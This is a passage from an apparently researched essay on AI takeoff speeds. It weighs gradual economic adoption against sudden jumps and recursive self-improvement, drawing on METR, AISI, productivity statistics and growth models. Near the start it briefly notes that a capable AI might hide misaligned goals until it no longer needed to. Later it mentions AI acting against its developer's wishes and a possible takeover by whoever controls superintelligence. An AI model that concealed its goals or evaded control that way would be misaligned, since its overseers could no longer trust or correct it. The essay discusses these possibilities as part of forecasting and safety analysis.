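If progress is continuous, dangerous abilities should appear first in weaker forms, but people need time to learn from them. If it takes nine months to find a problem, agree on a remedy and apply it, people could do this four times during Davidson's three-year takeoff but only once during the one-year takeoff in *AI 2027*.

Even then, people may not see the problem in the weaker system. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that a capable AI with the wrong goals might understand its situation and hide those goals until it no longer needed to. Its visible behaviour could then change suddenly even though its abilities had risen smoothly. Christiano's argument is about AI's abilities, so it doesn't rule this out.

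Continuous progress should also keep rivals close together, since a developer slightly behind has a slightly worse system with nearly the same effects. The AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead. But a short lead matters more as progress speeds up. At ten times the old pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the old pace. This is why the AI Futures Project fears that a handful of people could control the world's only superintelligences "for some months", and that this might be long enough to take over.

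In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the argument beyond AI companies. They expect that AI able to do research could bring a century of technological progress within a decade. If the last hundred years had been compressed in that way, the 13 days of the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. New weapons and claims on resources in space could require decisions within a few years of each other. They think some preparation has to start now, because AI advisers good enough to help may arrive after the first irreversible choices.

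On this view, a plan can be provisional, but it has to exist before progress speeds up. Christiano's immediate advice to the laboratories, as Patel reported it, was to pause algorithmic progress until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise a rival could steal a system during the takeoff, and a developer that saw its models going wrong could no longer slow down safely.

All of this assumes that very capable AI changes the world soon after it exists. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many less worried people now expect AGI very soon but think it will take a long time to transform anything outside the computer. To make the disagreement concrete, she imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She then asks how many years of progress,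 at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. MacAskill and Moorhouse's picture implies ten or more. Someone who expects factories, experiments and customers to limit the pace would give a much lower number.

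## The case for gradual change across the economy

Two independent arguments support the view that AI will spread gradually through the economy, with many firms and institutions sharing in the change. Robin Hanson argued in his debate with Yudkowsky that no single project would outgrow the economy around it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the economy can absorb AI only slowly.

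### Why one project rarely outgrows the rest

Early in his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers what would persuade them, as investors, that the plan of an imaginary company called UberTool had even a tiny chance of working. UberTool has found a set of tools that help to improve one another. It plans to keep nearly all its improvements to itself, use the tools to build better tools, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to take over most industries. People have always used tools to improve tools, but Hanson counted at most three occasions on which this greatly changed the world's growth rate.

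He thought the plan would fail because, as he had argued in Engelbart's case, most of the small innovations a project needs come from outside it. Suppose 100 equal projects each make one improvement a year. A project that hides its own and copies everyone else's ends the year with 100 improvements, while its rivals have 99. If the others share only with projects that share in return, it ends the year with one. It doesn't get far ahead in either case. Eric Drexler's later picture of AI as many specialised services is based on a similar economy.

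The argument assumes that a large project is no more inventive than several small ones with the same total resources. If one large AI were much more inventive than many small ones, it could pull ahead even while selling every improvement it made.

Language models have mostly developed as Hanson expected. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3 as the sum of many small improvements. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scorecard of the debate, pointed out that computing power also mattered far more than Yudkowsky's account had suggested. Rivals have to buy their own chips even when they can copy the ideas.

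Hanson did not expect slow change. He had calculated that an economy in which machines could fully replace human workers might double every few months, so the view that change will take decades has to rest on a different argument.

### From methods to changed organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy gradually in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so the title misleads many people. They mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that its effects depend on what people and institutions do with it. Slow change is their median expectation, and they give no probabilities.

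Their main claim is that a long chain of steps separates a better AI model from a changed economy. Narayanan set out the steps in a talk at the World Bank:

| Step | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials with and without the product | Reliability, and the last details of real use |
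| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn; safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

Legal work shows the steps between an AI capability and an economic benefit. A model that passes the bar exam has shown a capability, but most of a lawyer's work is unlike the exam. A useful product also has to cite real cases every time. Lawyers then have to learn when to trust it, and firms and courts may have to change their procedures. Even then, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to produce more arguments, their clients may gain nothing.

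Reliability is a separate problem from capability because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task without error only 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Narayanan expects much of the improvement to come from practice in real organisations, which takes time and is expensive where mistakes have serious consequences.

Ajeya Cotra disagreed in a conversation published as *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan, 2025). She suspected that AI was unreliable because it lacked one or two general abilities, such as noticing and correcting its own errors. If so, developers could fix many products at once by supplying them. Narayanan accepted that his argument does not rule this out. He said that strong transfer from games and simulations to messy real tasks would be strong evidence against his position.

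The last step has historically been the slowest. The IMF (2025) describes research by the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam power raised British productivity noticeably only after 1830, about sixty years after James Watt patented his engine. Steam-powered industries were at first too small to affect overall productivity, and workers had to move into factories. Electricity later required factories to redesign their production lines. AI needs no new wiring in most offices, so it may spread faster than either, but it still has to fit into organisations designed for other ways of working.

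In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their framework, because it concerns the steps that come after a model is built. Most AI news therefore doesn't test the framework, and any real test has to use evidence from those later steps.

They also complain that people confuse access with use. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but apparently took another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. The low figure reflects product design as much as slow human habits, since use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the type of model automatically.

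### Tasks that resist automation

Economists have a related argument that does not depend on how quickly people adopt AI. Suppose a company takes 100 days to develop a product, and AI makes 90 days of that work instant. The other ten days remain, so the company works only ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. In general, if AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *a*) + *a*/*s*)

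When *a* is 90%, making that share of the work 10 times faster makes the whole 5.3 times faster, and making it 100 times faster makes the whole 9.2 times faster. Beyond that, almost the only way to go faster is to automate some of the remaining 10%. If AI made 99% of the work instant, the maximum overall speed-up would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold.

The economist Eli Dourado applied this reasoning to whole industries. In passages quoted in *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, he predicted that people would see machine learning everywhere except in the productivity statistics, unless governments also fixed land-use rules, energy and transport projects, and the cost of clinical trials. A huge efficiency gain in a small industry does little for the whole economy. If media production used 2% of the economy's resources and AI made it ten times as efficient, the saving would be 1.8%.

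American history supports the idea of bottlenecks. The economists Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. But most productivity growth came from giving machines new tasks. They calculate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the old ones, the private business sector would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) between 1950 and 2023.

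That finding supports the case for slow change less than it first appears to. If new tasks drive growth, a technology that takes on new tasks unusually fast should bring unusually fast growth. A tenfold increase in output would also be enormous, about as much as the US economy grew in the seventy-odd years after 1950. The calculation limits how much output can rise for a given share of automated work, but the disagreement is about how fast that share will grow.

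Software is a good test case because AI is most capable there and few regulations stand in the way. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, building it and delivering it to users. AI reduces the work of building. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, yet they released software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remained unclear.

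This is better evidence for bottlenecks than the history of steam, because the capability has arrived and its effect on output is still modest. But it doesn't show that the bottlenecks will last. Deciding what to build is also intellectual work, and people who expect superintelligence expect AI to do it better than any manager. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with both other views on this, because they think better capabilities alone will not overcome the bottlenecks.

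### The 2026 figures

More than a billion people now use AI. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had risen only 2.1% in the year to the third quarter. It rose an average of 2.0% a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2025, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*.

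All three views are compatible with a billion people trying a cheap and useful product, so the number of users does not help to choose between them. Hours of use are more informative because they better reflect how much work people do with AI. In his World Bank talk, Narayanan said that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but that they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that an hour of work with AI produced about a quarter more. These figures are now old.

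The productivity figure is evidence against the view that the AI of 2026 would already have transformed the economy, but it is much weaker evidence about what comes next. In the earlier example, where AI output triples every year, growth is still only 2% four years before AI produces three quarters of all output. People who expect a sudden jump would not expect the statistics to move beforehand.

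A single year of productivity data is also too noisy to reveal a small effect. The preliminary figure for productivity growth in the year to the third quarter of 2025 was 1.9%. One quarter later, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 2.8%. Nobody could have identified a half-point contribution from AI in either number.

AI investment is the least useful evidence for deciding between the views, because it mainly shows what investors expect. Axios reported in November that this investment helped raise US economic growth to an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. But a new data centre counts as output when a company builds it, whether or not it later makes anyone more productive.

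Productivity growth several years after AI became able to do most office work would be better evidence. If growth stayed near 2%, it would strongly support Narayanan and Kapoor, while a rise to 10% would show that the limits they describe had not held.

### Research inside AI companies

The main reply is that slow adoption elsewhere, such as in a hospital that takes ten years to change its procedures, does not slow research inside AI companies. Cotra told Narayanan that developers might use AI almost entirely to build better AI and hardware, while selling just enough to keep investors interested. The public would then see modest products for a few years, followed suddenly by a far more capable system.

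METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic gives the reply some support. Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in a year as they would previously have gained in two, and that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. He also points out that Anthropic commissioned the report, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public. Even so, research at a leading developer appears to have sped up a great deal while national productivity growth barely changed.

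Narayanan's most direct answer is that companies need customers to learn. He argues that AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing real work, so slow adoption will also slow research. METR's estimate doesn't refute this, because Anthropic also sells its models widely. But AI research happens largely on computers, where a developer can test many ideas without waiting for a customer.

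Another answer is that AI research has bottlenecks of its own. Narayanan expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the hard-to-specify work in between. His September note discussed a chart from Anthropic in which the highest level of automation still stood at zero. He adds that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and that AI could make this worse by steering everyone towards the same ideas. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) also thinks AI is helping to improve itself but will not produce a fast takeoff.

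Finally, Narayanan told Cotra that the rest of the world would change gradually no matter what happened inside the companies. She replied that they were asking different questions. AI will not have replaced every job until the most cautious employer adopts it, but one early user is enough to cause a catastrophe. Neither criminals nor an AI system acting against its developer's wishes would wait for regulators. Evidence about adoption can't easily answer Cotra's point, because the slow steps are mostly ones that lawful businesses have to take.

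Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on resilience, or defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They want society to meet weak versions of each threat early and strengthen its defences as AI improves. They worry that trying to keep AI from spreading would make the first failure much more sudden. Like the case for continuous progress, this plan depends on having time to learn from weaker systems. Narayanan told Cotra that he could support some form of pause if a trial showed that AI could help high-school students make smallpox, provided the pause would keep that capability from attackers.

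Narayanan and Kapoor have since given more weight to AI that improves itself. In 2025 they argued that self-improving AI would not lead to superintelligence because the obstacles lay outside the AI. They conceded only in a footnote that achieving self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong. By July 2026, Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* defended the framework "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for instance through self-improvement. He still did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. In September he wrote that AI developing AI with no people involved could break the balance that keeps humans in control, and that regulators should target it.

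He had already told Cotra that he would revise much of his position if records from inside the companies showed AI leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Both want companies to disclose enough for outsiders to find out whether this is happening.

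## Whether AI progress comes in jumps

Narayanan defends his framework only until a discontinuity occurs, and Yudkowsky's original theory predicts one. Nobody can check either position without a rule for what counts as a jump. The usual rule compares an advance with the trend before it:

size of the jump = time the old trend would have needed for the advance − time that actually passed

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures a jump by how many years it puts a technology ahead of its old trend. In its worked example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The old trend would have needed 100 years to gain those 200 units, and five years passed, so the jump is 95 years. A negative result means progress fell behind the trend.

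### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts used this rule to find out how often technologies jump. Its researchers collected inventions that they or others suspected of being abrupt, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, then looked for historical data on each. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of earlier progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no reasonable continuation of it would have reached the new point. Ten events met both conditions:

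| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
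| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

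Large jumps do happen, and some of them mattered a great deal. AI Impacts found large, robust jumps in 12 of 38 trends (32%), but it went looking for trends with jumps, so this share is at best an upper limit on how common they are. Even in those trends, large, robust jumps supplied on average only 14% of the total progress. *A prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower figure of 8%. Its author counted 12 "big" discontinuities in 50 technologies, guessed that a third of them would survive closer study, and thought that even 8% might be too high.

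The size of a jump also depends on which trend one expects to continue. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a trend of steady or exponential growth in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the faster-than-exponential growth in warships of the time. The choice of measure also matters. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. Nuclear weapons were the largest jump of all, but they did not clearly make explosive power cheaper.

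In several cases the jump was the start of a faster trend. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, considered the new rate a more basic change than the jump in such cases.

Two of the trends come from AI. The rating of the best chess program had no jump of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, did not produce a jump that large in error rates either. These results are weak evidence for continuity, because a ten-year threshold is much too coarse for AI.

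### Time horizons in early 2026

METR's time horizon shows how coarse AI Impacts' standard for a jump is. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *METR Time Horizons* puts its doubling time since 2024 at about 105 days. Even a moderate jump by AI Impacts' standard requires ten years of progress at once, which is about 35 doublings at that pace. A new model would therefore need a time horizon some 30 billion times as long as the old one. Any jump people are likely to see in AI will be equal to months of progress at the previous pace.

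In April 2026 many people thought they had seen one. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and announced Claude Mythos Preview 61 days later. METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and that of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a range from 8.5 to 55. The old trend would have covered the step from 12 to 16 hours in

105 × log₂(16 ÷ 12) ≈ 44 days

The same calculation for the ends of METR's range gives:

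| Time horizon of Mythos Preview | Days of the old trend | Size of the jump, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | −52 | −113 |
| 16 hours | 44 | −17 |
| 55 hours | 231 | +170 |

The central estimate shows no jump, with progress slightly behind schedule, while the highest estimate puts Mythos Preview more than five months ahead of schedule. The data are insufficient to tell which estimate is right.

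The range is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the months up to February, describes even the expanded set as "nearly saturated". When a model completes almost every task, the estimate depends on a few successes or failures on the longest ones.

The starting figure is doubtful too. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that at an 80% success rate instead of 50%, Opus 4.6 falls almost exactly on a straight line through two earlier models. Some METR staff suspected that noise had inflated the 50% figure. If the true value was 8 hours, the step to 16 hours was a full doubling, and Mythos Preview was 44 days ahead of the trend.

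Anthropic's data suggested a much bigger step. The company tracks its models on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. When it fitted a trend whose slope changes at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, 4.28 times as fast. Two months at that rate equal more than eight months at the earlier rate, which would put Mythos Preview over six months ahead of the earlier trend.

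That reading depends heavily on where Anthropic places the bend. Only the newest results fall after Opus 4.6, so the steep slope reflects little more than the gap between two models. When Anthropic put the bend one model earlier, at Opus 4.5, growth rose to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times the old rate. The same two months then equaled less than four months of progress at the old rate. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, scored on the old trend line.

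Later scores make a lasting change of pace more likely than a single leap. Anthropic's models gained 10.5 points on the company's index between June 2024 and February 2025, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its unreleased internal models gained as much in about three months, between August and November 2026, in two steps of 6 and 4.5 points. Whatever caused the acceleration, it looks more like the lasting period of faster progress in superconductors after 1987 than the single leap of the Paris Gun.

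A six-month jump would still matter. It is small compared with the three-year takeoff in Davidson's simulation, but half of the one-year takeoff in *AI 2027*.

### Training loss and capability scores

Time horizons and the capability index gave conflicting results for one model over two months. Training loss, a third measure, has conflicted with the index for years. Loss measures a language model's errors in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, so lower is better. It does not cover the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

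Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that loss is the best guide to AI progress, because most other methods only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it alone as the basis for limits on AI. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, listed these values from the charts:

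| Model | Training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so only models from the same company are comparable on loss.

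Loss did not improve between GPT-4o and o1, but OpenAI gained 15.5 points on the index in about seven months, as much as Anthropic's models used to gain in a year. The difference is reinforcement learning, which OpenAI applied to o1 on a large scale. Conversely, GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one.

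The main acceleration appears about two years earlier in the public capability index than in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on the index rose by 90% in April 2024, about when developers turned to reinforcement learning. The METR time horizon sped up by 40% that October. OpenAI's loss shows no such change in 2024. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year for three years, until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The capability index did not speed up nearly as much in 2026.

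All of these are changes of slope, which fits the second view. But they weaken one of its practical implications, that people can predict the next system's abilities from the last one's. A developer who used loss to forecast o1 from GPT-4o would have expected no improvement. The index would have given a better forecast, but it combines many tasks into one number, and that average can rise smoothly even when models go from failure to success on a particular task within months.

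### How steady progress produces a sudden ability

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a simple example of steady progress producing a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing is about 1,600 miles. Over the next 16 years aeroplanes improved steadily in both speed and range. The extra speed didn't affect the Atlantic record until they had enough range to cross, so the 1919 flight was about four times as fast as the best liner.

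Grace points out that an observer could have predicted the 1957 jump in the same way. A missile flies most of its course unpowered, so it has to leave at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Anyone following the speed of rockets could have seen that the first one with enough range would be far faster than any aircraft.

Researchers had a similar argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) reported that some abilities, such as multi-digit arithmetic, were absent in smaller models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that the abruptness came mostly from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten digits and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 70% of the time scores 3%, and one that gets each right 97% of the time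 scores 74%. If each correct digit earned credit, the score would rise more gradually, from 70% to 97%.

All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the sudden curves, but a person who needs the whole answer can't use one with only seven of ten digits right, so for them the ability really is sudden. Scoring also doesn't explain every case. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit.

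The clearest recent case of a jump is a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 and 12 out of 12. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them some extra access at the start. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the network to hold out much longer.

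Nobody can say how many months ahead of the trend this was, because every earlier score on the test was zero, which leaves no trend to compare it with. Other tests of the same two generations show a large but partial gain. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the average success rate in simulated start-to-finish attacks rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On the hardest set of tests where either model had any success, the rate rose from 17% to 39%. Both models scored zero on a still harder set.

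Part of the explanation is the same as for ten-digit answers, because an attack has many steps and one failure can end it. Attacking AISI's earlier, easier network, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a first version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three attempts out of ten and a newer version in six. If all the steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, its success rate per step would have risen only from about 96.3% to 98.4%.

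The same arithmetic explains Zero Energy less easily. To go from 10% to 90% on a chain of 32 steps, a model has to cut its failure rate per step from about 7% to 0.3%, a twentyfold improvement. Irregular's results do not suggest an improvement of that size. More likely, one or two obstacles stopped GPT-5.6 Sol every time and GPT-6 Astra could get past them. AISI says that the newer models found attack paths nobody had deliberately built in, and Constantin reports that they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

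A pass-or-fail test also hides progress beyond the passing threshold. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both have a perfect score, but the median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Zero Energy therefore gives some support to each side of the argument about jumps. It shows that a dangerous ability can go from absent to reliable in one generation of models while general capability improves smoothly. Scores on the graded tests rose by much less, so it isn't evidence of a jump in general capability. Christiano could be right about the general trend, and people could still be unprepared for a dangerous ability.

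Better forecasts of particular abilities would help. Pachocki has linked abilities to levels of loss. He says a model at about 0.76 on OpenAI's scale began to produce breakthroughs in mathematics, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68. 机器之心 puts the company's unreleased November model at 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the pace since February, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months after that model. But Pachocki has not said which abilities should appear at that level, so almost any impressive result would seem to confirm his prediction. If OpenAI named an ability and a level of loss beforehand, outsiders could test whether loss predicts when an ability will suddenly appear.

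## Whether automated AI research speeds itself up

AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. If better AI makes AI research faster, and faster research makes better AI, progress could accelerate even without more chips. This would be a software intelligence explosion. Bostrom described the same loop in words, as a relation between effort and recalcitrance, and researchers have since written it as an equation with terms they can try to measure.

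### The standard model

The equation comes from a model of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the version for AI:

rate of change of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is software efficiency, the amount of useful work AI does with a given amount of computing.
- *L* is research labour, and δ is how productive each researcher is.
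- λ captures duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by only 52%.
- β captures ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24% unless more researchers join.

While people do the research, *L* grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI can do all of it, labour depends on the software itself. If *C* is the compute that runs AI researchers, then *L* = *CA*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many. Putting this into the equation and dividing by *A* gives

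growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ because it adds labour, and divides it by 2^β because new ideas are harder to find. With compute fixed, growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, that is, when *r* = λ/β is above 1.

This *r* is the returns to research effort, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. At an *r* of 1.5, doubling cumulative research makes the automated workforce 2.8 times as large, which is more than the twofold increase needed to keep progress steady. At 0.8, the workforce becomes only 1.7 times as large, so progress slows.

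Ord instead uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, his *r* is 1.2 and the usual one is 1.5. Both cross 1 at the same point, so either one shows whether growth accelerates, but their values are not otherwise comparable.

The model leaves out improvements in the researchers' intelligence. Ord calls the process it describes a "labour explosion" and thinks the model gives something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

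### Two cases

Suppose that compute stays fixed and that efficiency is growing sixfold a year on the day automation is complete. If *g* is the growth rate, then *g* changes at the rate (λ − β)*g*², and the time it takes for the pace to change by a factor *m* is

years = (1 − 1/*m*) ÷ ((λ − β) × ln 6)

In the first case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so *r* is 1.5. The pace is ten times as high after 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 1.79), or about 2.5 years. In the second case, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 0.8, and the pace halves after (−1) ÷ (−0.1 × 1.79), or about 5.6 years.

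| Years after full automation | Pace if *r* = 1.5 | Total gain in efficiency | Pace if *r* = 0.8 | Total gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | | 1 | |
| 1 | 1.6 | 9-fold | 0.85 | 5-fold |
| 2 | 3.5 | 550-fold | 0.74 | 21-fold |
| 2.5 | 10 | 100,000-fold | 0.69 | 41-fold |
| 5.6 | | | 0.5 | 1,000-fold |

The last row is blank for the first case because the equation gives infinite efficiency after 2.8 years, so it must stop being accurate before then. Even the slowing case brings a thousandfold gain in under six years. The two cases are also hard to tell apart early on, because after a year the gain is ninefold in the first case and fivefold in the slowing case, and published estimates of how fast efficiency is growing today differ by more than that.

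Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 1.5 years. Their starting point is nearly the same, with efficiency doubling in the first 4.5 months, and their *r* is lower, at about 1.39 instead of 1.5 (they use a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01). But the speed depends on the difference between λ and β, which is 0.39 in their calculation instead of 0.2. In the formula above, that brings 2.5 years down to 1.3. The remaining difference is mostly because they fix the length of the first doubling and have each later one take 76% as long as the one before, so that nine doublings take 17 months.

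A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Duplicated effort would make it less than twice as fast, and Ord gives 1 as the maximum for λ. If one keeps Chan and colleagues' *r* but sets λ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 1.8 years. So an estimate of *r* can show whether an explosion would happen, but not how long it would take.

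None of these figures includes the jump in labour on the first day of automation. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day, and that AI uses about 500,000 to do a day of a researcher's work. That would be equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands. Taken literally, a λ of 0.6 implies that replacing 4,000 people with the equivalent of 20 million would immediately make progress over a hundred times faster. A safer conclusion is that nobody knows what λ is at that scale, because researchers have tested such models mostly on industries that grew by a few per cent a year.

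### Estimates of the returns to research

In practice, economists estimate *r* by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of the research workforce over the same years. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this in 2025 for three areas of AI research, and Chan and colleagues rely on their central estimates, which run from 1.2 to 1.9. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets some of them beside earlier estimates by Davidson and Houlden and by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

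| Field | Estimate by | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Computer vision | Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1, and even that estimate may be too high. Developers were buying far more compute during the years the data cover, and some of their best ideas, such as the transformer, save a lot of compute in large training runs but little in small ones. Part of the progress may therefore have come from having more chips, in which case *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips.

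Other errors go the opposite way. Most estimates count only improvements to the first stage of training, but developers have made much of their recent progress in later stages. The labour figures are also rough, because Ho and Whitfill counted only people who had published papers in each field and missed those in neighbouring fields whose ideas it borrowed. Taken together, the estimates make an *r* above 1 more likely than not for language models, but they could easily be wrong by enough to reverse that conclusion.

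### Chips for experiments

The standard model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, but those researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If chips for experiments are scarce, adding researchers mostly lengthens the wait to use them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thought and experiments can replace each other. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for fewer experiments with more thought, for instance by designing each one more carefully, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress.

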